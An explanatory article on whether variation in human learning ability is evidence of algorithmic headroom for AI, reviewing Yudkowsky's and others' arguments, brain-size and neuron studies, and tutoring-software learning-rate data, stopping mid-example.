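# Differences in human learning ability as evidence that better learning algorithms are possible

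## The argument and what it assumes

People differ widely in how much they learn and what they discover. A few solve problems that a whole profession has failed to solve, while many never become comfortable with school algebra. Yet human brains share the same basic anatomy, vary only modestly in size and use roughly the same power, between 10 and 20 watts. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer that small changes in how a brain learns can bring large gains, and that learning algorithms much better than the ordinary human one are possible, in brains or in machines. A learning algorithm here is the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to experience. The inference is about algorithmic headroom, which is the gain still possible from better learning methods with the same hardware, energy and data.

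Critics reply that the differences between people have other causes, such as training, motivation, prior knowledge, narrow specialization or biological defects. Writing out the argument helps show where the two sides disagree.

1. People differ greatly in what they learn and discover.
2. Their brains are alike in size, energy use and basic plan.
3. So small changes in how a brain works bring large gains in what it can do.
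4. So the ordinary brain is far from the best possible learner.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps in this rough form. Step 3 is more open to dispute because it assumes that results differ because of how people's brains work, not because of what they have studied or for how long. Whether the differences between brains are "small" also depends on how they are measured. Two brains of equal weight and power use may differ in a great many of their roughly hundred trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even if two people differed by only a few genes, or by nothing an anatomist could see, engineers might still be unable to work out how to copy the difference.

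Step 4 goes further still. If an exceptional person runs a better algorithm on ordinary hardware, the ordinary brain has at least that much room for improvement. But the first three steps don't rule out a limit just above the exceptional person's ability. Anyone who puts the limit much higher must either extrapolate or give separate reasons for thinking that brains are poorly designed.

### Where the argument comes from

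The best-known picture behind the argument comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky drew two scales of intelligence. The first, which he took to be the everyday view, runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, the last two almost together, and the line continues far to the right. He placed the two men close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he described any genetic differences between them as "engine tweaks". The gap between either man and a chimpanzee is much larger.

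Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the diagram at a 2006 conference and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. The two may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky's scale measures distance between brain designs, whereas a scale of intellectual achievement could easily put Einstein far from everyone else. The headroom argument requires people to be close together in brain design but far apart in achievement. If they were also close together in achievement, their differences would not show that small changes in design can have large effects.

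In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the brain is poorly designed because evolution shaped humans for hunting and for arguing over the meat, people show systematic biases, and a brain with trillions of synapses needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. He did not base this conclusion on differences between people. A later version of the argument, which circulated on internet forums about AI risk, used those differences as its evidence. According to this version, all modern humans have nearly the same hardware and receive nearly the same amount of "training data", so the gaps in their abilities show that small tweaks to brain architecture, learning algorithm or curriculum can unlock large gains. Including curriculum considerably weakens the case for better algorithms, because a better curriculum is better data, and two people who take in equal amounts of experience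 may have spent it on very different things.

More recently, Davidson and Houlden attached a number to the argument in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They tried to estimate how far human learning is from the effective limits of software, the point beyond which better software can no longer raise performance on fixed hardware. They allowed a factor of perhaps 3 to 10 for the kinds of change that already make some people more able than others. This was one of the smaller items in their list, which also included a factor of 10 to 100,000 for the possibility that a human lifetime supplies far too little data for a brain of human size, and 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm. In total, they put the effective limits 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above human learning, and called their inputs massively uncertain. Someone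 could therefore leave out human differences and still believe there is a great deal of room for improvement.

### Von Neumann and Ramanujan

Discussions of the argument often return to two mathematicians. The first, John von Neumann (1903–1957), did important work in quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained that he uses von Neumann to mark the far end of the human range because many people consider him the smartest person who ever lived, and because the other great minds of his time found him frightening. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether such a brain pointed to "a species superior to that of man". Yudkowsky drew the fairly modest inference that something other than brain size must be able to raise scientific output a great deal. Von Neumann's output was well over twice that of an average person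 of his era, yet he did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size.

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) also appeals to the argument's defenders because good teaching seems a poor explanation for his achievements. He had little formal training in higher mathematics and learned much of it alone, from a few books. Some forum commenters even say that he must have run a better algorithm on the standard human hardware, possibly with less computation than other people use.

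Others find the examples unpersuasive. In the comments on *Brain efficiency*, a long LessWrong essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, one reader cited von Neumann as proof that a brain can be orders of magnitude more productive while using about the same energy. The essayist rejected this claim, since he had mentioned von Neumann only to illustrate that people can learn reasonably efficient mental arithmetic, a skill far outside anything evolution selected for. He thought the brain already learns about as efficiently as a conventional machine of its size and power could. To support this, he compared professional Go players with Go programs. He estimated that AlphaGo, the first program to reach champion level, trained on about 400,000 games, roughly ten times as many as a professional plays in a career. He put its successor AlphaZero at about 40,000, level with the professional,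 though it evaluated far more imagined positions for each move. The comparison is evidence against the idea that brains learn badly compared with the machines of 2021, but it doesn't show how good an undiscovered algorithm would be.

The stories about both men are weak data. Admirers picked the two out after the fact from among billions of people, and the anecdotes that survive are the ones people found worth repeating. Bethe's remark reached the public through a magazine profile published in the year von Neumann died. A more serious problem is that nobody recorded what either man knew at the start, how many hours he put in and what he knew at the end, all of which are needed to work out how fast he learned. Von Neumann grew up in a wealthy Budapest household with private tutors, and Ramanujan filled notebooks with mathematics for years before anyone in Cambridge had heard of him. The two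 lives show that a human brain can produce such work, but not which feature of the brain, or of the life, was responsible.

### Two conclusions

Writers on the subject often conflate the conclusion that AI will pass quickly through the human range, from the level of a slow person to that of a genius, with the conclusion that abilities far above that range are possible. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) treats them separately, asking first how much more capable than humans AI could become, and then how easily it could get there.

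Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) sets out, then disputes, the argument that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability. According to this argument, the slowest and sharpest humans have almost identical brains, so the human range must be narrow within the space of possible minds, and AI development will cross it "in a blink". Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." This conclusion assumes that two minds with similar designs take similar effort to build. Grace rejects the assumption because the smartest people may only be better instances of a design that everyone shares. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that in field after field, computers took decades to get from mediocre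 human performance to the level of a genius, which also gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

Quick passage does not require anything above Einstein. Machines could race through the human range and stall at the top of it.

Better learning algorithms might exist even if they take a century to find. Human differences are evidence for them only if the best learners owe their advantage to something a better method could reproduce on the same hardware, and if further gains of the same kind are possible beyond the best learners' level. A commenter on Grace's post similarly thought that the similarity of human brains shows greatly superhuman intelligence is physically possible, but has no immediate bearing on whether it will arrive suddenly. Grace replied that she also expected AI far beyond human abilities, but did not see how the similarity of brains showed this. *The range of human intelligence*,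 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that the human range is wide compared with the range of abilities below it, and explicitly leaves aside how far abilities could extend above it.

Some arguments for the second conclusion don't rely on human differences. Yudkowsky based his claim of "great visible headroom" above the human level mainly on psychologists' findings about human error. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from speed and copying. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. This is room for better hardware, so it doesn't count toward algorithmic headroom as defined above. Some critics think the world's unpredictability limits the value of intelligence, since forecasting a chaotic system takes exponentially more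 data the further ahead the forecast reaches. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that such limits exist but replies that humans may be far from them.

### Learning rate and competence

Step 1 refers to what people "learn and discover", which combines competence with learning rate, and Barnett thinks that much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Competence is what a person can do now, however much time and teaching it took. Learning rate is how much a person's performance improves per unit of practice or instruction. Barnett takes the distinction from Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, who observed that people call a child intelligent for the capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence.

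Barnett's example is Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess champion. Carlsen could beat him blindfolded, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five and Barnett has hardly played at all. If the learning rate stays constant, the relation is simple:

competence = starting competence + learning rate × hours of practice

A player who practices three hours a day for twenty years accumulates about 22,000 hours, a thousand times as many as a casual player with 22 hours. That difference in practice would produce a very large gap in competence even if both people learned at the same rate.

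If knowledge makes further learning easier, small differences in learning rate can produce large differences in competence. Suppose skill grows in proportion to its current level. In the time an ordinary learner takes to multiply a starting skill by 100, someone whose growth rate is 20 percent higher multiplies it by 100 to the power 1.2, or about 250. A wide spread in competence is therefore compatible with nearly equal learning rates, and only measuring the rates directly can show how unequal they are.

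In 2019 Barnett believed that people's learning abilities were close to equal. He argued that people listen to lectures and read at similar speeds, and retain less when they try to go faster. He offered two testable versions of this claim. The first is that people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. The second is that most people could learn anything that the top people can learn if they really tried. He supported the second with an analogy from Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy. Four centuries ago about 15 percent of western Europeans could read, and an educated person then might have guessed that good schooling could raise the figure to 20 or 30 percent. People who now guess that only a fifth of the population could master calculus may be underestimating people in the same way.

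The evidence about lectures and reading is thin because it concerns how fast people take material in, and two students can hear the same lecture at the same pace but learn very different amounts from it. More than a year later, Barnett withdrew the stronger claim. He wrote that learning rates are "still highly unequal", though less unequal than performance on tasks that people have already learned. One critic suspected the reverse, that expert plumbers are all about equally good and the brighter ones became experts sooner. Barnett answered that plumbing may have a low skill ceiling, unlike chess or Go. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case whether people differ more in learning rate or in performance depends on the task.

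### Rival explanations

Even a large, well-measured difference in learning rate would not show that the faster learner has a better algorithm. The difference has at least six possible explanations, and several may apply to the same person.

- A better algorithm: the exceptional brain changes itself by a different and more effective rule. This is the only explanation that yields step 4 directly.
- Better settings of the same algorithm. Engineers who train neural networks choose quantities such as how far each example shifts the network's connections, and a good choice can make unchanged code learn much faster. Brains may vary in comparable ways. Gains from tuning count as headroom, but they end at the best setting.
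- Better implementation quality, meaning how well an individual brain realizes the design that all humans share. An ordinary brain would then have room to improve, up to the level of a human brain without faults. How far a new design could go would remain unknown.
- More or better data. An early start, good books, a private tutor or years of deliberate practice, which is practice designed to improve performance and accompanied by feedback, could all produce a prodigy with an average brain.
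- More motivation. Much of its effect passes through data, since keen people practise longer. Researchers can equalize the hours, but the keen student may still concentrate harder within each hour.
- Narrow specialization: the person devotes an unusual share of ordinary capacity to one field and has less left for the rest. The total would be no greater than anyone else's.

AI Impacts raises several of these doubts about its own evidence. It mentions one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, when a third of entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. The group concedes that such gaps may come more from learning, non-cognitive skills or a set of separate abilities than from a general ability.

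### Statistical terms

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Most IQ scales set the mean at 100 and the SD at 15 points, so about one person in 44 scores above 130 (two SDs above the mean) and about one in 740 scores above 145 (three SDs above). An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. SDs are also relative, so they cannot show whether the human range is wide or narrow in absolute terms. Even a population of near-identical people would have members three SDs above its mean. Supporting step 1 with a ratio requires a quantity such as the hours a person takes to reach a fixed standard.

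Scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. People who do well on vocabulary, for example, also tend to do well on pattern puzzles and memory for digits. The general intelligence factor, or g, is a single statistical factor that captures much of this shared variation. Because g summarizes a pattern across people, finding that high scorers learn faster doesn't show whether the cause is a better algorithm, fewer faults or something else. The factor does bear on specialization, however, since trade-offs between abilities would tend to produce negative correlations.

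Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Heritability describes a population and can change when circumstances do. If a country gave every child the same schooling, the variance due to schooling would vanish and the heritability of test scores would rise, although nobody's genes had changed. High heritability makes it harder to attribute differences to upbringing alone. It does not show whether the differences come from better algorithms, better settings or better implementation, since genes could affect any of these. It also does not rule out motivation or data as causes. A child with a genetic leaning towards books will read more of them, and the effect of that reading will be counted as genetic.

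## Brain size, energy use and measured intelligence

The argument from human differences requires exceptional learners to have brains of roughly ordinary size and energy use. If the best learners had twice as much brain tissue as everyone else, or used twice as much energy, their achievements would be evidence that more tissue or energy improves learning, and would give little reason to expect better learning methods.

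From the 1830s, researchers in Europe and Russia collected the brains of dead scientists and artists and looked for physical signs of genius, but according to the review *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, they learned little about exceptional talent. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure the brains of living people and compare the measurements with intelligence test scores. Nearly all of these people fall within the ordinary range of ability, so any conclusion about geniuses involves some extrapolation.

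### Brain volume and test scores

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests on average. Researchers express the strength of this link as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when their values lie exactly on a rising straight line. The square of r is the share of the variance in one quantity that can be linearly predicted from the other.

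Early studies exaggerated the link between brain size and measured intelligence. The first published MRI study found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students, and estimates fell as samples grew (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019, *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*). The largest meta-analysis, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people. It found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people, so brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in their scores.

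Meta-analysts must decide which studies to include and how to combine them, and earlier teams had reached quite different answers. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation in 432 defensible ways, such as with or without patients, children or the weaker tests. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the 0.20s. The team also suspected that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results. Two statistical corrections for missing studies lowered the estimate to 0.20 or 0.21, and the team concluded that 0.24 is probably an upper limit.

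Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates argued in 2017 that the true figure is closer to 0.40, because short or narrow tests measure intelligence badly and so understate the link. The 2022 data support their point about the tests, since the correlation was 0.31 for the tests that best captured g and 0.19 for the next grade down. But when Pietschnig and colleagues applied Gignac and Bates's preferred selection criteria to the larger set of studies, they got 0.34. Even a correlation of 0.40 would leave 84 percent of the variance unexplained.

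Two large studies used UK Biobank, a long-running health study of half a million British adults, some of whom have had brain scans. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019), Cox, Ritchie and colleagues analyzed data from 18,426 people aged 44 to 81. They estimated general intelligence (g) from four short tests and, after adjusting for age and sex, found a correlation of 0.276 between g and total brain volume.

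Nave and colleagues studied 13,608 people, registered their analysis plan in advance and used stricter controls. They adjusted for height, because tall people have larger brains and score slightly higher, and for genetic ancestry, because groups with different ancestry may have grown up in different conditions. With these controls, the correlation between brain size and test scores was 0.19. It remained 0.19 when they replaced the ancestry controls with place of birth and a measure of neighborhood deprivation.

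Their main test was a noisy measure, with only 13 questions and a two-minute limit. People who took it twice got scores that correlated at between 0.60 and 0.69. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of this reliability:

corrected r = 0.19 ÷ √0.60 ≈ 0.25

This is close to the figure from the meta-analysis, but the results are not fully independent. Both UK Biobank studies drew on the same pool of volunteers, and the meta-analysis includes about 8,000 people from the Cox study.

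### A worked example

Suppose someone scores 160 on an IQ test, four SDs above the mean, as about one person in 32,000 does. The best guess for that person's brain volume, also in SDs above the mean, is the score multiplied by the correlation:

expected volume = 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 SD

The people Cox and colleagues studied had an average brain volume of 1,168 cubic centimeters, with an SD of 111, or 9.5 percent of the average. The high scorer's brain would therefore be about 107 cubic centimeters, or 9 percent, larger than average. That SD pools men and women, who differ in average brain size, so the expected excess over other people of the same sex is smaller, at 7 or 8 percent. Other estimates of the correlation give the following results.

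| Correlation | Source | Expected volume above the mean | Extra brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest estimate in Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.40 SD | 4% |
| 0.19 | Nave and colleagues | 0.76 SD | 7% |
| 0.24 | Main estimate in Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.96 SD | 9% |
| 0.276 | Cox and colleagues | 1.10 SD | 10% |
| 0.37 | Highest estimate in Pietschnig and colleagues | 1.48 SD | 14% |

In a sample of 46 men that Scott Alexander mentions on Slate Star Codex, the largest brain was more than 40 percent bigger than the smallest.

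The extra tissue is also associated with very little of the extra ability. Someone whose brain is 0.96 SD above average in volume has an expected score only 0.24 × 0.96 = 0.23 SD above the mean. That is about 3.5 IQ points, out of the 60 that separate the high scorer from the average person. With a correlation of 0.40 it would be about 10 points. Brain volumes vary almost as much among people with the same score as in the whole population. If volume and score both follow bell curves, about one in six people who score 160 have smaller brains than average.

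The example assumes that the link between volume and score holds at the extremes, and it may not. Nave and colleagues found that the link seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with unusually large or small brains. A perfect score on their test was only about three SDs above the mean, so the test could not have identified anyone at four. If the link weakens at high scores, exceptional people's brains are even closer to average size than the table suggests.

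A correlation also doesn't show that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Nave and colleagues warn that heavy use of the brain may change its anatomy, and that people with larger brains may have had better schools or health care in ways the controls missed. Comparing the sexes gives another reason for doubt. Men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger than women's, so if each extra SD of volume raised scores by 0.24 SD, men would average about 5 IQ points more than women. Yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

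The premise therefore holds for brain size. Exceptional people probably have slightly larger brains than average, but the difference is far too small to explain much of their advantage.

### Energy use

The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight and uses about 20 percent of the energy the body spends at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. For an adult who uses 80 watts at rest, that is 16 watts. If energy use rises in proportion to volume, a brain 9 percent larger than average would use about 1.4 watts more.

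Some early evidence suggested that able people's brains use less energy during mental work. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues injected eight men with a radioactive form of glucose, the brain's main fuel, and gave them a hard test of abstract reasoning. A positron emission tomography (PET) scan then showed how much glucose each part of the brain had taken up. The men with the best scores had used the least glucose. In 1992 Haier's group scanned another small group of men before and after several weeks of practice at the video game Tetris. Their scores rose about sevenfold, while glucose use fell in much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

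These results gave rise to the "neural efficiency" hypothesis, that more intelligent people's brains do the same work with less activity. But the samples were tiny, and with eight people, an observed correlation of −0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.96. The Tetris study also allows another explanation of the 1988 result. If practice lowers energy use, the best scorers may have used less glucose because that kind of puzzle was already easier for them.

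Later studies, mostly using MRI or scalp recordings of electrical activity, only partly confirmed the idea. In *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009), a review of this work, Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink concluded that more intelligent people tend to show less brain activity on easy and moderately hard tasks, mainly in the frontal areas. On difficult tasks they often show more, perhaps because they keep trying while less able participants give up.

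The neurologist Marcus Raichle estimated in 2006 that responding to the demands of the moment may take as little as 0.5 to 1 percent of the brain's total energy, because most of its activity continues whether or not a person is working on a problem. Even a large difference in the energy two people use on a puzzle would therefore barely change their totals. This makes it reasonable to assume that people's brains use similar amounts of energy, although the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on brain size. PET studies have been too small, and too focused on single tasks, to show how total energy use varies with ability across the population.

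### Equal size is not equal hardware

Critics of the premise can accept these figures and still object that volume and wattage are crude ways to compare brains. Alexander similarly argues on Slate Star Codex that brain size understates the differences between people, because most harmful mutations make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

Brain size can be a misleading guide to intelligence when comparing species. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are not obviously cleverer. A 1.4-kilogram human brain holds about 86 billion neurons (nerve cells). According to Scientific American, a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold as many, because rodents' neurons grow larger as the brain expands. People differ from one another far less than species do, but two human brains of equal volume could still differ in the number, size, speed or wiring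 of their cells.

*Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence about human cells. Surgeons who operate on epilepsy or tumors deep in the brain sometimes have to remove healthy tissue to reach the diseased part. The team obtained such tissue from the temporal lobes of 46 patients who had taken an IQ test shortly before surgery, and recorded from single neurons in living slices of it.

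In 72 neurons from 25 patients, the total length of the dendrites, the branching fibers through which a neuron receives signals, correlated with IQ at 0.51. The same study included recordings of the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons use to send signals, in 129 neurons from 31 patients. When a neuron fires repeatedly, its spikes begin to rise more slowly. During rapid firing, spikes kept 84 percent of their initial speed in patients with IQs above 100, compared with 74 percent in patients with IQs below 100. The correlation between IQ and spike speed was between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on the measure.

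Computer simulations suggested how the two findings might be related. The team modeled each of the 72 neurons and fed each model a rapidly changing input. Models with large dendrites produced sharper spikes and could follow inputs that changed 400 to 500 times a second, while those with smaller dendrites could follow only about 200 changes a second. A neuron that responds more precisely passes on more of the information it receives.

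These correlations are about twice as strong as those for brain volume, but far less certain. With 25 patients, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.14 to 0.75. The first MRI study of brain volume also found a correlation of 0.51, and later research found about half that. The team typically had only two or three neurons per patient, all from one part of the brain. They found no sign that illness had affected the results, but could not compare the patients with healthy people. The highest IQ in the group was 125, so the study provides no direct evidence about exceptionally intelligent people.

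Researchers do not yet have a simple rule for whether denser nerve fibers go with higher intelligence. Goriounova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Erhan Genç and others, which used scans of healthy people to estimate how densely dendrites fill the cortex. Higher scorers had lower density. Goriounova's team thought this could fit their own result, since large neurons are less tightly packed. *Scientists identify a crucial brain feature connecting genetics to intelligence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more recent study, which found that people with higher intelligence had a greater density of nerve fibers within certain connections between brain areas. The two findings could both be true, because one concerns the cortex and the other concerns the connections.

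White matter consists largely of the long, insulated fibers that carry signals between distant parts of the brain. Water diffuses more easily along these fibers than across them, so researchers can use scans of its movement to judge how well organized the fibers are. Cox and colleagues found only weak correlations between these diffusion measures and g (0.09 and −0.07). When they analyzed them together with grey- and white-matter volume and visible white-matter damage, the diffusion measures added almost nothing. All these measures combined explained about 6 percent of the variance in g, no more than total brain volume does alone. *The neural determinants of age-related changes in fluid intelligence*, another UK Biobank study, did find that white-matter organization (in 8,839 people) and grey-matter volume (in 9,931) each explained some of the variance in reasoning scores that the other did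 not. It used a single test and preselected brain regions, which may explain the disagreement.

Age made a larger difference. Cox and colleagues could explain 13.6 percent of the variance in g from the combined measures in the older half of the sample and 5.4 percent in the younger half. One plausible reason is that brains wear out at different rates. If so, part of the difference between older people reflects damage.

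Scientific American describes a 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi, who found that people with higher IQs had shorter paths between brain areas, with fewer intermediate stops. In 2009 Edward Bullmore and his collaborators found, in a study of only 29 people, that those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. Direct connections take up space and use energy. Doubling the width of an axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output, doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. Two brains could therefore use the same amount of energy quite differently, and one might get better results.

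### Separating hardware from algorithm in a brain

None of these cellular differences has to involve a better learning algorithm. A simple model of learning, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, helps to show why. In this model, the connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together:

change in connection strength = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η (eta) sets the size of each change. Real synapses follow more complicated rules, but there are several ways to improve even this one.

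If neurons become faster or less noisy, x and y reflect the person's experience more accurately. The person may learn more because the implementation has improved, but the rule is the same. A better value of η would be a better setting of the same algorithm. A new rule would require changing the formula itself, for example by adding a term that strengthens connections only when the result was better than expected. Large dendrites and fast spikes fit most naturally under implementation quality, because they affect how well a neuron carries signals and need not change what it does with them.

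That classification is hard to apply to a brain, which has no program stored separately from the hardware that runs it. A synapse holds part of what a person has learned, takes part in the person's thinking and contains the molecules that carry out further learning. Many synapses grow stronger when the sending neuron fires a few thousandths of a second before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. A neuron that fires more promptly might therefore strengthen different connections and so change what the brain learns. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that human synapses recover from use three to four times faster than rodent ones. This difference is also hard to classify, because faster recovery lets a synapse carry more signals, as better hardware would, but also changes the activity that the learning rule works on.

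It is just as hard to say whether the brain's wiring counts as hardware or software. Engineers call the pattern of connections in an artificial neural network its architecture, and they usually count a better architecture as a software improvement because the same chips can run either version. By that standard, a person whose brain areas have more direct connections may have a better design that others could copy. But if those connections use more or thicker fibers, the person also has more hardware.

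A practical test for separating better algorithms from better hardware is whether engineers could reproduce the advantage on a fixed computer by changing only the program. They could reproduce a new learning rule this way, and a new wiring pattern if it needed no more connections than the old one. They could not reproduce faster spikes, because a program cannot make a chip's transistors switch faster. Bigger dendrites are a borderline case. They may let each neuron do more computation, but a computer would need extra operations to imitate them.

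These studies of brain scans and tissue samples cannot determine which kind of advantage exceptional people have, partly because they compared brain measurements with intelligence test scores and did not measure learning. Someone with faster neurons might answer more questions in two minutes without learning more from an hour of teaching.

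## Learning rates of students using tutoring software

Educational software routinely records how quickly ordinary students improve, which nobody did for von Neumann or Ramanujan. It stores every attempt at every exercise, in order, along with whether the answer was right. Researchers can use these records to estimate learning rate separately from competence. The best-known estimate poses a problem for the headroom argument, because students seemed to differ a great deal in what they knew when practice began but very little in how fast they improved.

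The estimate comes from *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023). Ken Koedinger, a cognitive psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his team had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast. They analyzed 1.3 million practice attempts by 6,946 people, from late elementary school to college, in 27 datasets covering mathematics, science and languages. Some students used intelligent tutors, which follow their work step by step and give hints, while others used online courses or educational games. Most had already heard a lecture or read about the topic.

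These programs corrected mistakes immediately, offered explanations on demand and gave repeated practice. Koedinger's team called these "favorable learning conditions", a phrase from Benjamin Bloom, who had claimed that most students learn at similar rates under such conditions. A National Academy of Sciences report had stated that high-ability students learn faster. According to the team, neither Bloom nor the report offered evidence.

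### The learning-curve model

The researchers first divided each course into small skills, which they called knowledge components. For example, a student has to know that multiplication comes first to solve 30 − 2 × 8, but can solve 2 × 8 − 30 by working from left to right, so the two problems may involve different skills. The researchers compared several ways of dividing each course and kept the one that best predicted students' answers.

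They then modeled the chance of a correct answer, p, on a scale called log odds:

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

An accuracy of 50 percent is 0 on this scale, 65 percent is 0.62 and 80 percent is 1.39. The scale accounts for improvement getting harder near the top, so going from 50 to 55 percent is a gain of 0.20, while going from 90 to 95 percent is a gain of 0.75.

The model is a straight line on this scale, with a starting level and a slope:

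log odds = (θ + θ_student + β_skill) + (δ + δ_student + γ_skill) × T

T is the number of times the student has already practiced the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, made up of an overall average (θ), an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second bracket is the gain per attempt and has the same three parts. The most important term here is δ_student, which is how much faster or slower than average a student improves.

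In the typical dataset, students started at 0.638 log odds, or about 65 percent correct, and gained 0.09 per attempt. After seven attempts, they would be at 0.638 + 7 × 0.09 = 1.27, or 78 percent. Koedinger's team counted a skill as mastered at 80 percent and calculated how many attempts students would need to reach that level, first for students who differed only in starting level and then for students who differed only in learning rate.

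| Percentile | Accuracy at the start | Attempts to reach 80%, by starting level | Attempts to reach 80%, by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 55% | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 50th | 66% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 75th | 75% | 3.7 | 6.9 |

A student who starts at the 25th percentile needs nine or ten more attempts than one who starts at the 75th, but a slow learner needs only one more attempt than a fast learner.

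Koedinger and colleagues gave several pieces of evidence that their model could detect differences in learning rate. In the model's estimates, skills differed widely in how fast students learned them, with a spread about seven times as large as the spread between students. When the team simulated students with very different learning rates, the model detected the differences. Students' rates also stayed similar when the researchers looked only at easy skills or only at hard ones. Including individual learning rates improved the model's fit in 21 of the 27 datasets by one standard criterion, and in 15 by a stricter one, so the differences between students were often detectable, though small.

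### Why rates might be similar

Koedinger and colleagues think students start at different levels mainly because some have had more practice before the course. For example, a child may have used fractions while making pancakes with a parent. Similar learning rates are harder to explain, because students who know more in general should also find it easier to learn new things. The team suggests that students can learn the same skill in different ways. One student may already understand how to subtract negative numbers, while another may use a number line instead.

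If this explanation is right, learning rates should vary more in subjects that offer fewer routes. They varied more in languages, where students must memorize arbitrary facts, such as the fact that English speakers put "the" before the names of oceans but not lakes. The learning rates of the middle half of students spanned 0.045 log odds per attempt in the language datasets, 0.017 in mathematics and 0.008 in science. But there were only six language datasets, and the team proposed the explanation after seeing the results. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) still describes the idea as untested.

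The team concluded that with good conditions and enough effort, "anyone can learn anything they want", including advanced calculus. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger said the data showed that achievement gaps come from differences in learning opportunities. However, the study did not follow anyone from arithmetic to advanced calculus, and similar progress on small skills does not guarantee that everyone could learn advanced calculus.

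### Replications

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to data from more than 15,000 students who used MATHia, a mathematics tutor, in the 2022–2023 school year. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia. They first reproduced the original results on five of Koedinger's datasets, then analyzed about 820,000 new attempts in six topics, mostly about area and geometry.

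Starting levels again varied much more than learning rates. Depending on the topic, the gap between students at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.75 to 1.32 log odds in starting level and 0.006 to 0.118 log odds per attempt in learning rate. Average gains were 0.16 to 0.48 log odds per attempt, so students at the 75th percentile learned roughly 4 to 30 percent faster than students at the 25th. Simpson and colleagues warned that the model is new and that its estimates of the overall starting level were surprisingly uncertain.

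*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in chemistry courses at two-year colleges, based on more than 612,000 interactions with online course materials. Students with weaker math preparation started lower on math-heavy topics but improved at nearly the same rate as other students.

### What students learn before practice begins

Justin Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the starting level does not measure what students knew before the lesson. In Koedinger's data, the lesson usually came before the first recorded attempt, so a student who learned a lot from it would appear to have started with more knowledge. Skycak taught mathematics in an accelerated school program, where some students understood a new idea after one demonstration and others needed many examples.

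Suppose Ann and Ben would each get 30 percent of questions right (−0.85 in log odds) before a lesson. After the same lesson, Ann gets 75 percent right (1.10) and Ben gets 55 percent (0.20), close to the 75th and 25th percentiles in Koedinger's data. From then on, both gain 0.09 in log odds per attempt.

Ann: (1.39 − 1.10) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 3 attempts to reach 80 percent

Ben: (1.39 − 0.20) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 13 attempts to reach 80 percent

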